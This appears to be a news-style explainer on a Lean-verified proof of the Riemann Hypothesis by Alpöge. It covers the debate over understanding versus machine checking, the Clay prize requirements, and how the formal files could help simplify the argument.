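Alpöge is nearly certain that his proof is correct and wants to understand it. The order was the reverse for an earlier proof, of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced that proof in 1998, and twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were "99%" certain of it. Hales already understood the argument but wanted certainty, so he started a project to check it by machine, which took from 2003 to 2014.

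Mathematicians can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Thousands of published results, such as Robin's inequality, assume the Riemann Hypothesis, and anyone who trusts the checks can now drop that assumption. But a proof of a famous conjecture usually also gives mathematicians new methods, and they can't apply or extend methods they don't understand.

Some mathematicians object more broadly. The Association for Human Mathematics published a protest against presenting this kind of work as progress in mathematics, and other researchers dismissed the protest as a profession defending its own interests. The two sides disagree about what mathematics is for. A mathematician can accept that the theorem is true and still think that Alpöge has not finished the work.

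The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians before it considers a prize. An archive without a paper may not meet the publication requirement. Even if a journal had published the proof that week, the institute could not have considered it before late 2028.

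The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote in their statement that they look forward to work explaining the new ideas, as the Russian report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) notes. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation of the methods. Alpöge plans talks and a proper write-up, and expects that mathematicians will be able to simplify the argument enormously.

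The Lean files should help mathematicians simplify the proof, even without comments. Each of the 819,000 lemmas and theorems has an exact statement, and a program can list which ones the final theorem uses. A mathematician can start from the final theorem, look for the few lemmas it mainly depends on, and try to replace long stretches of the proof with shorter arguments. After each change, Lean can check whether the new version still proves the same theorem.
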